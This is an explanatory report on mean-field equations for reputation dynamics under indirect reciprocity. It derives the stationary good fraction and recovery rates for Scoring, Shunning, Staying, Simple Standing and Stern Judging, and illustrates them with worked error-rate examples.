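# Mean-field equations for reputation dynamics and the cooperation levels they predict

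## Reputation, norms and errors: the model behind the equations

Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among people who may never meet twice. A person who helps others gains a good reputation, and third parties who know of it later help that person. Researchers study this mechanism with simple games in which every act of help or refusal can change the actor's reputation. A large population has too many opinions to track individually, so mean-field equations track averages, especially the share of people with a good reputation. The solutions predict how often people will help each other.

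Suppose Ben carries Anna's furniture up three flights of stairs. Carla hears about it, and when Ben's car breaks down a month later, she drives him to work, though she owes him nothing. Ben then refuses to help Dan, who is known for never helping anyone. Carla hears about that too. She can think less of Ben for refusing, or she can decide that Dan deserved to be refused. Her choice affects whether Ben gets his next lift and whether people like Ben can refuse people like Dan without losing help themselves.

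### The donation game and one round of play

The usual model of such favours is the donation game. Two people are drawn at random from a large population, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor may pay a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, with b greater than c. If the donor refuses, neither person gains or loses anything. Most papers call helping "cooperation" (C) and refusing "defection" (D).

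With b = 3 and c = 1, each act of help leaves the pair better off by 2 and the donor worse off by 1. A donor with no reputation to lose therefore does best by refusing. If everyone refuses, each person misses the net gain of b − c from donating once and receiving once. Reputation gives the donor a reason to help, because a donor who refuses today may be denied help by somebody else tomorrow.

*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) uses three strategies that are standard in the field. A share x of the population always intends to help, a share y always refuses, and the remaining share z are discriminators, who intend to help recipients they see as good and to refuse those they see as bad, so x + y + z = 1. These shares stay fixed while reputations settle, on the assumption that people change their strategies far more slowly than their opinions.

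One round then runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a donor and a recipient.
2. The donor forms an intention. Only a discriminator has to consult the recipient's reputation to do so.
3. The donor acts. A donor who meant to help sometimes fails.
4. Observers see the act and judge the donor by a social norm, a rule that turns the act and the recipient's reputation into a verdict of good or bad.
5. The verdict, which an observer occasionally records the wrong way round, replaces the old opinion of the donor. The recipient's reputation stays as it was.

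After that chance picks a new pair. Models differ in how many people observe each act, but the sequence is the same.

### Five norms

The literature returns again and again to five norms. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each of them.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
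| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Staying | good | bad | unchanged | unchanged |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |

The first two columns are the same for every norm, so the norms differ only when the recipient is bad, as in Ben's encounter with Dan. Under Scoring, only the act counts, so Ben is bad because he refused to help. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether or not he helps. Under Simple Standing, Ben is good whatever he does to Dan. Under Stern Judging, Ben is good if he refuses Dan and bad if he helps him. An observer who follows Staying keeps her previous opinion of Ben after this encounter.

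A norm is first-order if the verdict depends only on the donor's act, as in Scoring. It is second-order if the verdict also depends on the recipient's reputation, as in Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Under a third-order norm, the verdict depends on the donor's earlier reputation as well. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, a 2026 paper in which learning agents play a version of the game, defines the assessment rule as a function d(r, r′, a) of the donor's reputation r, the other player's reputation r′ and the act a.

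Staying is an awkward case for this scheme. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, proposed it as a way of abstaining from judgement, which takes less attention than a full third-order rule. But it produces the same opinions as a third-order norm in which the observer looks at the encounter and reassigns the old reputation, so the same equations describe both.

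The evidence is mixed on whether people consider the recipient's reputation at all when they judge a donor. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026), 604 people in Japan rated donors in short scenarios. They rated donors who had refused a good recipient lower than donors who had refused a bad one, which is evidence against pure Scoring. Tateishi and Imada also review earlier experiments, which had conflicting results. In one of these, participants gave neutral ratings to a donor who refused a bad recipient, which none of the four norms with a fixed good-or-bad verdict quite captures.

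### From image scoring to the leading eight

Scoring was the first norm to be modelled. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built a model of "indirect reciprocity", a term they took from the biologist Richard Alexander. Each player had an image score that began at zero, rose by one each time the player helped and fell by one each time the player refused. A player with strategy k helped anyone whose score was at least k. In one simulation of 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, the strategy k = 0 had displaced all others after 166 generations. With mutation, the population cycled instead. Overly generous strategies drifted in, defectors exploited them, and discriminators then drove the defectors back.

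To derive results analytically, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values, good if the player helped the last time they were a donor and bad otherwise. They wrote difference equations for how the shares of discriminators and defectors with each image change from one round to the next. These equations are precursors of the mean-field equations used now.

Under scoring, a single failed donation is enough to start a spread of bad reputations that eventually covers the population. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) describe this process in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. A donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, even among people who would have refused too. Those who then refuse this donor also become bad, and so on. The remedy, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden's idea of "standing" in the 1980s, is not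 to penalize a refusal when the recipient deserved it.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa turned the search for a good norm into an enumeration in *How should we define goodness?* (2004). A third-order norm has to give a verdict in eight situations (two reputations for the donor, two for the recipient, two acts), which allows 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A player's rule for acting has to cover four situations, which allows 16. Together they make the 4,096 candidates that Sasaki and colleagues mention, and eight of these stood out because they keep cooperation high and resist rival strategies when everyone shares the same opinions. Ohtsuki and Iwasa named them the "leading eight" in that paper, and in a second one, *The leading eight* (2006), they set out what the eight have in common. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under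 noise*, list four shared properties:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good (maintenance of cooperation).
- Donors who refuse good recipients become bad (identification of defectors).
- Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good (justified punishment).
- Bad donors who help good recipients become good again (forgiveness).

That leaves three verdicts open: on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, on a bad donor who does the same, and on a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each verdict can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only second-order norms among the eight, which also include the third-order form of Staying. Scoring and Shunning are excluded because justified punishment earns a bad reputation under both.

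Published tables of the leading eight norms don't all list the donor's and recipient's reputations in the same order, so the column headings need to be checked before tables are compared. Glynatsi and colleagues put the donor's reputation first, so GB means a good donor and a bad recipient. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, put the recipient's first, so GB means a good recipient and a bad donor.

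### Shared and private opinions

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of each person. In their model, one randomly chosen observer acts as referee and the whole population adopts the referee's judgment. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* points out that a central authority that keeps the records would have the same effect. The referee can still make mistakes, which the whole population then shares.

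Under private assessment, each observer keeps a personal opinion, so two observers can disagree about the same person. These disagreements can lead to new ones even when no one makes an error. Suppose that Ben and Anna think Dan is bad, Carla thinks he is good, and all three follow Stern Judging. When Ben refuses to help Dan, Anna judges Ben good because she thinks Dan is bad, while Carla judges Ben bad because she thinks Dan is good. Anna and Carla now disagree about Ben as well as Dan.

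The bookkeeping device for private opinions is the image matrix, the table of who thinks what of whom. Each row belongs to an observer and each column to a person under judgement, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Before Ben's refusal the matrix for the four neighbours might look like this:

| Observer | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
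| Carla | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |

Nine of the twelve entries are 1, so a random observer sees a random other person as good with probability 0.75. This probability is the good fraction, g, which Uchida and Sasaki write as r and Glynatsi and colleagues as h. The diagonal, which holds people's opinions of themselves, does not affect the other entries under the five norms and three strategies above, because discriminators look only at the recipient. It does matter for some third-order norms, including two of the leading eight, under which a bad donor should help a bad recipient and a good donor should not.

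When assessment is public, every column of the matrix is all ones or all zeros (ignoring the diagonal), so any single row gives everyone's reputation. Uchida and Sasaki simulated how this agreement breaks down among 100 players who follow Stern Judging. Everyone started out good, almost everyone observed each game, and observers erred 1 per cent of the time. After 50 updates the matrix still showed clear stripes, indicating that people mostly agreed about any given person, but after 5,000 the black and white cells were scattered without order.

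### Two kinds of error

A donor who intends to help may fail to, as when Ben promises Anna his evening and then comes down with flu. This is an action error, and it has probability e1. An observer such as Carla may also make an assessment error, with probability e2, by recording the opposite of the verdict that the norm prescribes. Under private assessment, observers make assessment errors independently of each other.

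This report follows Morsky and colleagues in assuming that an intended donation can fail but an intended refusal never turns into a donation. Sasaki and colleagues justify this asymmetry by a lack of resources, which can stop a person from giving but cannot make anyone give by accident.

A donor who means to help a good recipient can then come out good by two routes. Either the help arrives and the observer judges correctly, or the help fails and the observer gets that wrong too. The probabilities add up to

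ε = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1e2.

The running example sets e1 = e2 = 0.02, which gives ε = 0.9604 + 0.0004 = 0.9608. A donor who intends to refuse a good recipient gets a good reputation only if the observer makes a mistake, which happens with probability e2 = 0.02. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses the same two expressions with different symbols.

Not every paper follows this convention, and the choice changes the calculated reputations. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, action errors run both ways, so a donor who means to refuse helps with probability e1. The chance that such a donor looks good after meeting a good recipient rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392. The basic model of Glynatsi and colleagues has only assessment errors, which would raise ε from 0.9608 to 0.98. Their extension adds failed donations and a further error in which observers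 mistake a refusal for help. Published reputations can therefore differ for the same norm at the same nominal error rate, even when all the calculations are correct.

### How often will people help?

The aim is to predict how often people will help each other in the long run, given a norm and a mix of strategies. In the running example, players who always intend to help succeed 98 per cent of the time, and players who always refuse never help. Discriminators are harder to predict because they help only recipients they see as good, and how many of those they meet depends on g. But g depends in turn on how often discriminators have helped and whom they refused, so g and the discriminators' rate of helping must be calculated together.

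## From random encounters to a differential equation

The link between reputations and helping is easiest to write down when everyone has the same opinion of each person and everyone is a discriminator. The state of the population is then a single number G, the count of people with a good reputation among N, because it doesn't matter who those people are or who is looking at them. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, give this agreement about reputations as the reason one variable is enough, and rely on it to compare 1,048,576 pairings of a norm with a strategy.

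The fraction of players with a good reputation is g = G/N. One round of play can raise G by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and averaging over these outcomes gives the equation for g.

### One round among 100 people

Suppose that 80 of 100 people are good, that everyone judges by Simple Standing, and that both error rates are 0.02, as in the running example. We draw a donor and a recipient at random. Each is either good or bad, which gives four combinations.

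| Donor | Recipient | Probability | At g = 0.8 | The donor's intention | Chance that the donor ends the round good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | g² | 0.64 | help | ε = 0.9608 |
| good | bad | g(1 − g) | 0.16 | refuse | 1 − e2 = 0.98 |
| bad | good | (1 − g)g | 0.16 | help | ε = 0.9608 |
| bad | bad | (1 − g)² | 0.04 | refuse | 1 − e2 = 0.98 |

A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses to help, which counts as good under Simple Standing, so only an assessment error can leave the donor with a bad reputation.

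G changes only when the donor's reputation flips. A bad donor turns good with probability 0.16 × 0.9608 + 0.04 × 0.98 = 0.1929, which adds one to G. A good donor turns bad with probability 0.64 × 0.0392 + 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0283, which subtracts one. In the remaining 78 per cent of rounds, G stays the same. The expected change in G is therefore 0.1929 − 0.0283 = 0.1646 people per round.

There is a shorter way to the same number. Let F(g) be the probability that a randomly chosen donor ends the round with a good reputation. Under Simple Standing it depends only on the recipient, who is good with probability g:

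F(g) = εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g).

Bad donors turn good with probability (1 − g)F(g), and good donors turn bad with probability g(1 − F(g)). Morsky and colleagues write out gains and losses in this way for each of the five norms. When one subtracts the losses from the gains, the products cancel and the expected change in G is

F(g) − g.

A random donor is good with probability g before the round and F(g) after it, so the average change is F(g) − g. At g = 0.8 this is 0.9646 − 0.8 = 0.1646, as before.

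The probabilities in the table are based on independent draws of donor and recipient. This is slightly wrong in a population of 100, because nobody can be their own recipient. The exact chance that both are good is 80/100 × 79/99, or about 0.638 instead of 0.64, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Under Simple Standing, this difference doesn't affect the expected change, because the recipient, taken alone, is still a random member of the population.

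### From rounds to a unit of time

A change of 0.1646 people moves g by 0.0016 if N is 100 and by 0.00016 if N is 1,000. To remove this dependence on N, let N rounds make one unit of time, so that each person acts as donor once per unit on average. One round then lasts 1/N. Its expected effect on g is (F(g) − g)/N, and dividing by the length of the round gives F(g) − g. As N grows, the steps become smaller and more frequent, and the jagged path of g approaches a smooth curve that obeys

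dg/dt = F(g) − g.

For Simple Standing the equation in full is

dg/dt = εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g) − g.

The term −g accounts for the good verdicts that new ones replace, since reputations in the model do not fade with time. In one unit of time, each person receives one new verdict on average. F(g) is the share of new verdicts that are good, and g is the share of good verdicts among the old ones they replace.

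The choice of time unit is a convention. If the unit were one round, the right-hand side would be (F(g) − g)/N, and if it were 2N rounds, the right-hand side would be 2(F(g) − g). The unit changes how fast reputations appear to move, but not the value of g at which they stop moving. It does matter when comparing a simulated curve with a calculated one, because rounds must be converted to units of time. With N rounds per unit, 5,000 rounds among 100 people cover 50 units.

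The choice of time unit also explains a discrepancy between papers. In the games of Peña and colleagues, both players act at once and the observer judges both, so each encounter replaces two reputations. Their equation still has the loss term −g, which corresponds to a time unit of N/2 encounters. If the unit were N encounters, every term on the right-hand side would double.

### How the norm, the action rule and the errors enter

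Under a third-order norm the verdict can depend on the donor's own earlier reputation, so F needs a separate number for each row of the table. Write R(X,Y) for the chance that a donor with reputation X who meets a recipient with reputation Y ends the round good, where G stands for good and B for bad. Weighting the four chances by their probabilities gives the general equation

dg/dt = g² R(G,G) + g(1 − g)[R(G,B) + R(B,G)] + (1 − g)² R(B,B) − g.

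Glynatsi and colleagues use this form, writing h instead of g. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) groups the same terms differently, with those for good donors first and those for bad donors second.

Each coefficient combines an action rule, a norm and two error rates. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) calculate it in three steps, given below in this report's notation.

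1. The action rule P(X,Y) is 1 if the donor means to help and 0 if he means to refuse. Some donations fail, so the actual chance of help is (1 − e1)P(X,Y).
2. The norm prescribes one verdict if the donor helps and another if he refuses. Assessment errors turn a prescribed "good" into a probability of 1 − e2 and a prescribed "bad" into a probability of e2.
3. R(X,Y) is the average of the two resulting chances, weighted by how likely the donor is to help and to refuse.

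For a discriminator who meets a good recipient, these steps give ε under all five norms. A discriminator never helps a bad recipient, so only how each norm assesses refusal matters in that case. The five norms therefore give only three different equations in a population of discriminators.

| Norm | R(G,G) and R(B,G) | R(G,B) | R(B,B) | F(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, Shunning | ε | e2 | e2 | εg + e2(1 − g) |
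| Simple Standing, Stern Judging | ε | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 | εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g) |
| Staying | ε | 1 | 0 | εg + g(1 − g) |

Simple Standing and Stern Judging share a row because they differ only over donors who help a bad recipient, which a discriminator never does under public assessment. Scoring and Shunning coincide for the same reason. The norms in each pair give different results once some people help everyone, or once donor and observer can disagree about the recipient.

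The coefficient of g² in F is R(G,G) − R(G,B) − R(B,G) + R(B,B). This is zero for any norm and action rule that ignore the donor's own reputation, so F is linear in g for four of the five norms. For Staying, the coefficient is −1, and the equation becomes dg/dt = g(ε − g).

The entries for Staying are 1 and 0 if the observer records nothing. In the leading-eight version of Staying, the observer records the old reputation again and can make a mistake, so the entries are 0.98 and 0.02. The two versions therefore share an equation only if the observer copies old reputations without error.

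Richer norms still give a quadratic of the same form, with four coefficients. Peña and colleagues allow the verdict to depend on both players' acts and reputations. Such a norm has sixteen entries, so there are 65,536 possible norms. Since either player's attempt to help may fail, each coefficient averages over up to four outcomes of the encounter.

### Why the average is enough

The value of g follows a random path, but it stays close to the differential equation, which describes only its average tendency, because each round can change g by at most 1/N. In a population of 10,000, at least 500 reputations have to flip before g can move by 0.05. F(g) hardly changes during that time, so the rounds resemble repeated tosses of the same biased coin, and their random fluctuations largely cancel. Over one unit of time, the systematic changes add up to an amount that does not depend on N, while the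 remaining fluctuation is of the order of 1/√N.

The mathematician Thomas Kurtz turned this into a theorem about Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on their present state. G is a Markov chain because the odds for the next round depend only on how many people are good now. His paper *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes* (Kurtz, 1970) was concerned with biology, epidemiology, physics and chemistry, where scientists had long used smooth equations for populations that change one individual or molecule at a time.

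*Convergence of Feller Processes*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, states the theorem in full. The theorem has three main conditions: the average rate of change must approach a fixed function of the current state as N grows, that function must not be infinitely steep anywhere, and large jumps must contribute nothing in the limit. If the random process also starts close to where the solution of the differential equation starts, then for any time span and any positive tolerance, the probability that the two ever differ by more than the tolerance during that span goes to zero as N goes to infinity.

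Reputations under public assessment meet these conditions. The jumps have size 1/N, and the average rate of change, F(g) − g, is a polynomial. The theorem applies to events at random times, so the rounds should occur randomly at an average rate of N per unit of time, rather than at fixed intervals. This does not change the equation.

Darling and Norris (2007), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, work through several other processes with jumps of size 1/N at a rate proportional to N. In one, customers join a queue at rate N and each customer leaves at rate 1. The queue length divided by N follows dx/dt = 1 − x, which is the reputation equation for a norm that makes every donor good. They contrast this scaling with jumps of about 1/√N that occur at the same rate and average to zero. The random fluctuations then do not cancel, so the limit is random.

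The restriction to a fixed time span is a serious one, as another result of Darling and Norris shows. They give an explicit upper bound on the chance that a random path strays from the solution. For the reputation equation, the chance of a gap larger than η at any moment up to time t is at most

36t e^(2Kt) / (Nη²),

where K is the steepest slope of F(g) − g, about 1.02 for Simple Standing at the running error rates. With η = 0.05 and one unit of time, the bound is about 0.11 for a million people. With ten units, N has to exceed 10¹⁴ before the bound falls below 1 and begins to exclude anything. Real populations do far better than this. The bound allows for every small gap to grow exponentially, whereas under Simple Standing a population with too many good people tends to lose some and one with too few tends to gain some. Still, the exponential shows why a guarantee for a fixed span doesn't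 automatically extend to the long run.

Predicting cooperation requires knowing how the random process behaves in the long run. *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime* (Benaïm and Le Boudec, 2011) connects that behavior to the differential equation. If the equation's solution ends up at the same point from every start, the long-run distribution of the random process gathers around that point as N grows. The paper's extra technical condition holds here because g cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1. If the equation has several end points, or cycles, the result is only that the long-run distribution gathers on states to which the equation keeps returning, and it could be any mixture of them. The abstaining version of Staying comes close to having a single end point, but if everyone starts out bad, no donor ever meets a good recipient, so no one ever gets a new verdict.

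One can also model a small population without taking the limit. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* keeps the discrete count and uses the probabilities that it rises or falls by one, like the 0.1929 and 0.0283 calculated above for 100 people.

### What each assumption buys

Random mixing means that every pair of people is equally likely to meet, so the recipient is good with probability g, whoever the donor is. If people mostly met their neighbours, a donor's chance of meeting a good recipient would depend on where the donor lived, and g for the whole population would no longer determine what happens next.

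When everyone shares one opinion of each person, the donor and observer always agree about the recipient, so the table above needs only four rows. Such agreement can come from a central authority or from gossip, as Peña and colleagues note. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, the authority is a panel of Q members. Each member watches a different random act by the same donor, and the panel announces a good reputation if at least a fraction q of its members judge the donor good. Everyone who trusts the panel then holds the same opinion of the donor, based on several acts instead of one.

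The probability of each combination of donor and recipient reputations is a product such as g(1 − g) because the two reputations are independent. Random mixing guarantees this independence up to the 1/N correction, since a donor's reputation carries almost no information about whom he will meet. Independence would fail if the same pairs met repeatedly, because a donor's reputation would come to reflect how he treats one particular person. The products matter most for third-order norms, where the verdict depends on the donor's earlier reputation. Under Simple Standing, which ignores that reputation, F can be computed from the share of good recipients alone.

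F stays fixed while g changes because strategies are assumed constant. Morsky and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people may have many encounters before they reconsider how to behave, and that they cannot properly compare the payoffs of two strategies until reputations have settled. If strategies changed as quickly as opinions, their shares would need their own equations, and one would have to solve all the equations together.

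The donation game assumes that a donor faces one other person at a time. At most two reputations enter each encounter, so the equation is at most quadratic. With assessment errors, such an equation has a single long-run level of g. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, replaced the donation game with a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. With three players, three reputations enter and the equation becomes cubic. Of the 128 most robust pairings of norm and strategy in their three-player game, 12 can have two long-run levels with a tipping point between them. If too few people are good at the start, almost everyone ends up bad, even though the same norm would have sustained cooperation if more people had been good initially.

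### When the recipient's reputation changes too

In everyday life an encounter can also affect the reputation of the person on the receiving end. Observers may sympathise with someone who asks for help and gets none, or they may conclude that he must have deserved it. Murase and Hilbe add a second assessment rule for such cases. If R1 is the chance that the donor ends the round good and R2 the chance that the recipient does, the equation becomes

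dg/dt = g²[R1(G,G) + R2(G,G)] + g(1 − g)[R1(G,B) + R2(G,B) + R1(B,G) + R2(B,G)] + (1 − g)²[R1(B,B) + R2(B,B)] − 2g.

In both R1 and R2, the donor's reputation comes first. The loss term is −2g because each round now replaces two reputations, so each person receives two new reputations on average over N rounds. The ordinary model is the special case in which recipients keep their reputations, so R2 is 1 when the recipient is good and 0 when the recipient is bad. The R2 terms then add up to g² + g(1 − g) = g, which reduces the loss term from −2g to −g.

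Suppose that discriminators follow Simple Standing and that observers judge recipients as well as donors. Observers sympathise with a recipient who is refused help and judge him good, while a recipient who gets help keeps his reputation. Only good recipients get help, so the rule prescribes a good reputation for every recipient, and observers record it correctly 98 per cent of the time. At g = 0.8 the rate of change is 0.9646 + 0.98 − 1.6 = 0.3446. With verdicts on donors alone it was 0.1646, so the population recovers about twice as fast when observers also judge recipients.

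Murase and Hilbe show that when errors are rare, one mistaken bad reputation causes one refusal on average under the leading eight, but only half a refusal if a rule like this one for recipients is added. This faster recovery also makes a bad reputation less of a deterrent, because the first refusal can wipe it out. The leading eight can normally resist rival strategies whenever b is greater than c, but with sympathy for refused recipients they can do so only if b is more than twice c.

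## The stationary state when everyone follows the same rule

Reputations settle when new verdicts are good as often as the old ones they replace. Then F(g) = g, and the equation dg/dt = F(g) − g predicts no further change in g. A value of g with this property is a stationary state, written g* below. Individuals still gain and lose good reputations at g*, but the gains and losses balance on average.

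### Solving the equation

For Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the condition F(g) = g reads

εg + (1 − e2)(1 − g) = g.

Collecting the terms in g gives

g* = (1 − e2)/(2 − e2 − ε).

At the running error rates this is 0.98/1.0192, or 0.962. For Scoring and Shunning the condition is εg + e2(1 − g) = g, and the solution is

g* = e2/(1 − ε + e2) = 0.02/0.0592 = 0.338.

Under Staying, if observers abstain when the recipient is bad, the condition becomes g(ε − g) = 0. Its nonzero solution is g* = ε = 0.961.

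All these populations consist of discriminators who make the same mistakes at the same rates. Yet 96 per cent of people end up with a good reputation under Simple Standing, compared with only about a third under Scoring.

A third-order norm generally leads to a quadratic equation. With R(X,Y) again standing for the chance that a donor with reputation X who meets a recipient with reputation Y ends the round good, the equation is c2g² + c1g + c0 = 0, where

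- c2 = R(G,G) − R(G,B) − R(B,G) + R(B,B)
- c1 = R(G,B) + R(B,G) − 2R(B,B) − 1
- c0 = R(B,B).

Glynatsi and colleagues and Peña and colleagues both give the solution as

g* = [−c1 − √(c1² − 4c2c0)] / (2c2),

or −c0/c1 if c2 is zero. In a computer program it can be safer to use the equivalent form 2c0 / [−c1 + √(c1² − 4c2c0)], which covers both cases and doesn't divide by a c2 that may be close to zero.

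The leading-eight version of Staying, with its copying errors, requires the full formula. Its four chances are R(G,G) = R(B,G) = 0.9608, R(G,B) = 0.98 and R(B,B) = 0.02, which give c2 = −0.96, c1 = 0.9008 and c0 = 0.02. The square root is 0.9425, so g* = 1.8433/1.92 = 0.960. The other root is −0.022, which cannot be a share of people. The copying errors lower g* by less than a tenth of a percentage point compared with abstaining.

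### Why there is exactly one answer

The second root lies outside the range from 0 to 1 for every norm and action rule in this family if observers sometimes make mistakes. The signs of F(g) − g at g = 0 and g = 1 are enough to prove this.

1. At g = 0 everyone is bad, so the rate of change is R(B,B). Whatever the norm prescribes, an observer records "good" with probability at least e2, so the rate is positive.
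2. At g = 1 everyone is good, and the rate of change is R(G,G) − 1. An observer records "bad" with probability at least e2, so the rate is negative.
3. The rate changes continuously with g, so it must equal zero somewhere in between.
4. A quadratic has at most two roots. If both lay between 0 and 1, the curve would cross zero twice and have the same sign at both ends. It has opposite signs, so there is exactly one root in the range.

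The stationary state g* is stable because g rises when it is below g* and falls when it is above. The population therefore approaches g* from any starting point, so the long-run prediction does not depend on the initial reputations.

The proof needs both of its conditions. Without any errors, Scoring gives F(g) = g, so every value of g is stationary. If donations sometimes fail but observers never err, Scoring gives F(g) = (1 − e1)g, and the good fraction shrinks to zero. The proof does not cover the abstaining version of Staying, because R(B,B) is zero, which makes g = 0 a second stationary state. This state is unstable, since the rate of change g(ε − g) is positive when g is slightly above zero. The proof also fails for the cubic equations of Wei and colleagues, who base their analysis on the stable state with the highest good fraction.

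### Why the norms pair up, and when they separate

Scoring and Shunning have the same g*, as do Simple Standing and Stern Judging, because discriminators never help a bad recipient. If action errors occur in both directions, each with probability e1, a few bad recipients get help and the two norms in each pair have different values of g*.

| Norm | g* if only intended help can fail | g* if either intention can fail |
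|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.338 | 0.500 |
| Shunning | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Simple Standing | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Stern Judging | 0.962 | 0.961 |

g* changes most under Scoring because, apart from errors, a discriminator takes on the recipient's reputation. Discriminators help good recipients and are judged good for it, and they refuse bad recipients and are judged bad. Only errors change the overall share of good reputations, so g* depends on how often errors give a donor a bad reputation after meeting a good recipient, compared with the reverse.

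In the one-way model, a donor who meets a good recipient is judged bad with probability 1 − ε = 0.0392, because either the donation or the observer can fail. A donor who meets a bad recipient is judged good with probability 0.02, because only the observer can fail. The first error is almost twice as likely as the second, so only about a third of the population is good in the stationary state. With two-way action errors, both probabilities are 0.0392 and exactly half the population is good, a fraction that doesn't depend on the error rates. The fraction is also one half without action errors, because assessment errors are equally likely in both directions. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) reports the same value for Scoring in a model with continuous reputations, also regardless of the error rates.

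Reducing the error rates therefore does not raise g* under Scoring. With e1 = e2 = e, the formula for the one-way model simplifies to g* = 1/(3 − 2e), which gives 0.338 at an error rate of 2 per cent and 0.334 at 0.1 per cent. Under Simple Standing, the same reduction raises g* from 0.962 to 0.998.

### How one mistake multiplies

Suppose everyone has a good reputation, and Ben gets the flu and fails to help Anna. He now has a bad reputation until his next turn as donor. Each person is donor and recipient equally often, so on average one discriminator meets Ben as a recipient before then. Say it is Carla, who refuses to help him.

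Under Scoring, Carla becomes bad too and can pass the bad reputation on, which is why Sasaki and colleagues call a bad image "contagious" under this norm. Under Simple Standing, Carla stays good, so the bad reputation spreads no further than Ben.

The slope of F, written F′, measures how contagious a bad reputation is. If Carla meets a good recipient, she comes out good with probability 0.9608. If she meets Ben instead, under Scoring the probability is 0.02. Ben's bad reputation therefore produces 0.9608 − 0.02 = 0.9408 further bad reputations on average, and this is F′ for Scoring. Each of those produces another 0.9408, and so on. The total, counting Ben's own, is

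1 + 0.9408 + 0.9408² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9408) = 16.9.

One failed favour thus leads to about 17 bad reputations. Under Simple Standing, Carla gets a good reputation with probability 0.98 if she refuses Ben. This is slightly higher than the 0.9608 if she had met a good recipient, because an intended refusal cannot fail. F′ is therefore 0.9608 − 0.98 = −0.0192, and one failed favour leads to a total of 1/1.0192, or about 0.98, bad reputations.

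This explains the whole gap between the two norms. In a population where everyone is good, donors acquire bad reputations by mistake at a rate of 0.0392 per person per unit of time under either norm. Each bad reputation lasts one unit on average, so the bad fraction is 0.0392 × 16.9 = 0.662 under Scoring and 0.0392 × 0.98 = 0.038 under Simple Standing. The corresponding values of g* are 0.338 and 0.962.

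A norm doesn't have to approve of every justified refusal to shorten the chain. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) describes a family of norms under which refusing a bad recipient counts as good with probability q. Scoring and Shunning have q = 0, while Simple Standing and Stern Judging have q = 1. In a population of discriminators under public assessment, the stationary state is

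g* = [e2 + q(1 − 2e2)] / [1 − ε + e2 + q(1 − 2e2)].

The good fraction is 0.75 when q = 0.1 and 0.93 when q = 0.5. Most of the increase comes from the first few refusals that observers excuse, because under Scoring each excused refusal prevents a long chain of further refusals.

Glynatsi and colleagues give a general condition for errors to die out in this way. As errors become rare, nearly everyone ends up good if R(G,G) = 1 and R(G,B) + R(B,G) > 1. A bad donor who meets a good recipient becomes good with probability R(B,G), and a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad with probability 1 − R(G,B). The sum exceeds 1 when the first probability is larger than the second. It is 2 for Simple Standing and exactly 1 for Scoring, so under Scoring these meetings turn bad donors good only as often as they turn good donors bad.

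### How fast reputations recover

The quantity 1 − F′ that fixes the length of the chain is also the rate at which a disturbance fades. For the four norms with a linear F, the distance from the stationary state shrinks exponentially:

g(t) − g* = [g(0) − g*] e^(−rt), with r = 1 − F′.

The recovery rate r is 0.059 for Scoring and 1.019 for Simple Standing. A disturbance halves in 11.7 units of time under Scoring and in 0.68 units under Simple Standing. In a population of 100, that is about 1,170 rounds and 68 rounds, respectively. A norm that amplifies errors also recovers from them slowly, because a long chain of bad reputations takes a long time to end.

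A short simulation with few errors can make Scoring look like a successful norm, because the good fraction falls slowly. If everyone starts good, the fraction is still 0.70 after ten units of time, when each person has been donor ten times on average. This is about twice the stationary value of 0.338, and the fraction takes about 71 units to come within 0.01 of that value. The decline is slower when errors are rarer. If both error rates are 0.1%, the recovery rate is 0.003 and half of the decline takes 231 units.

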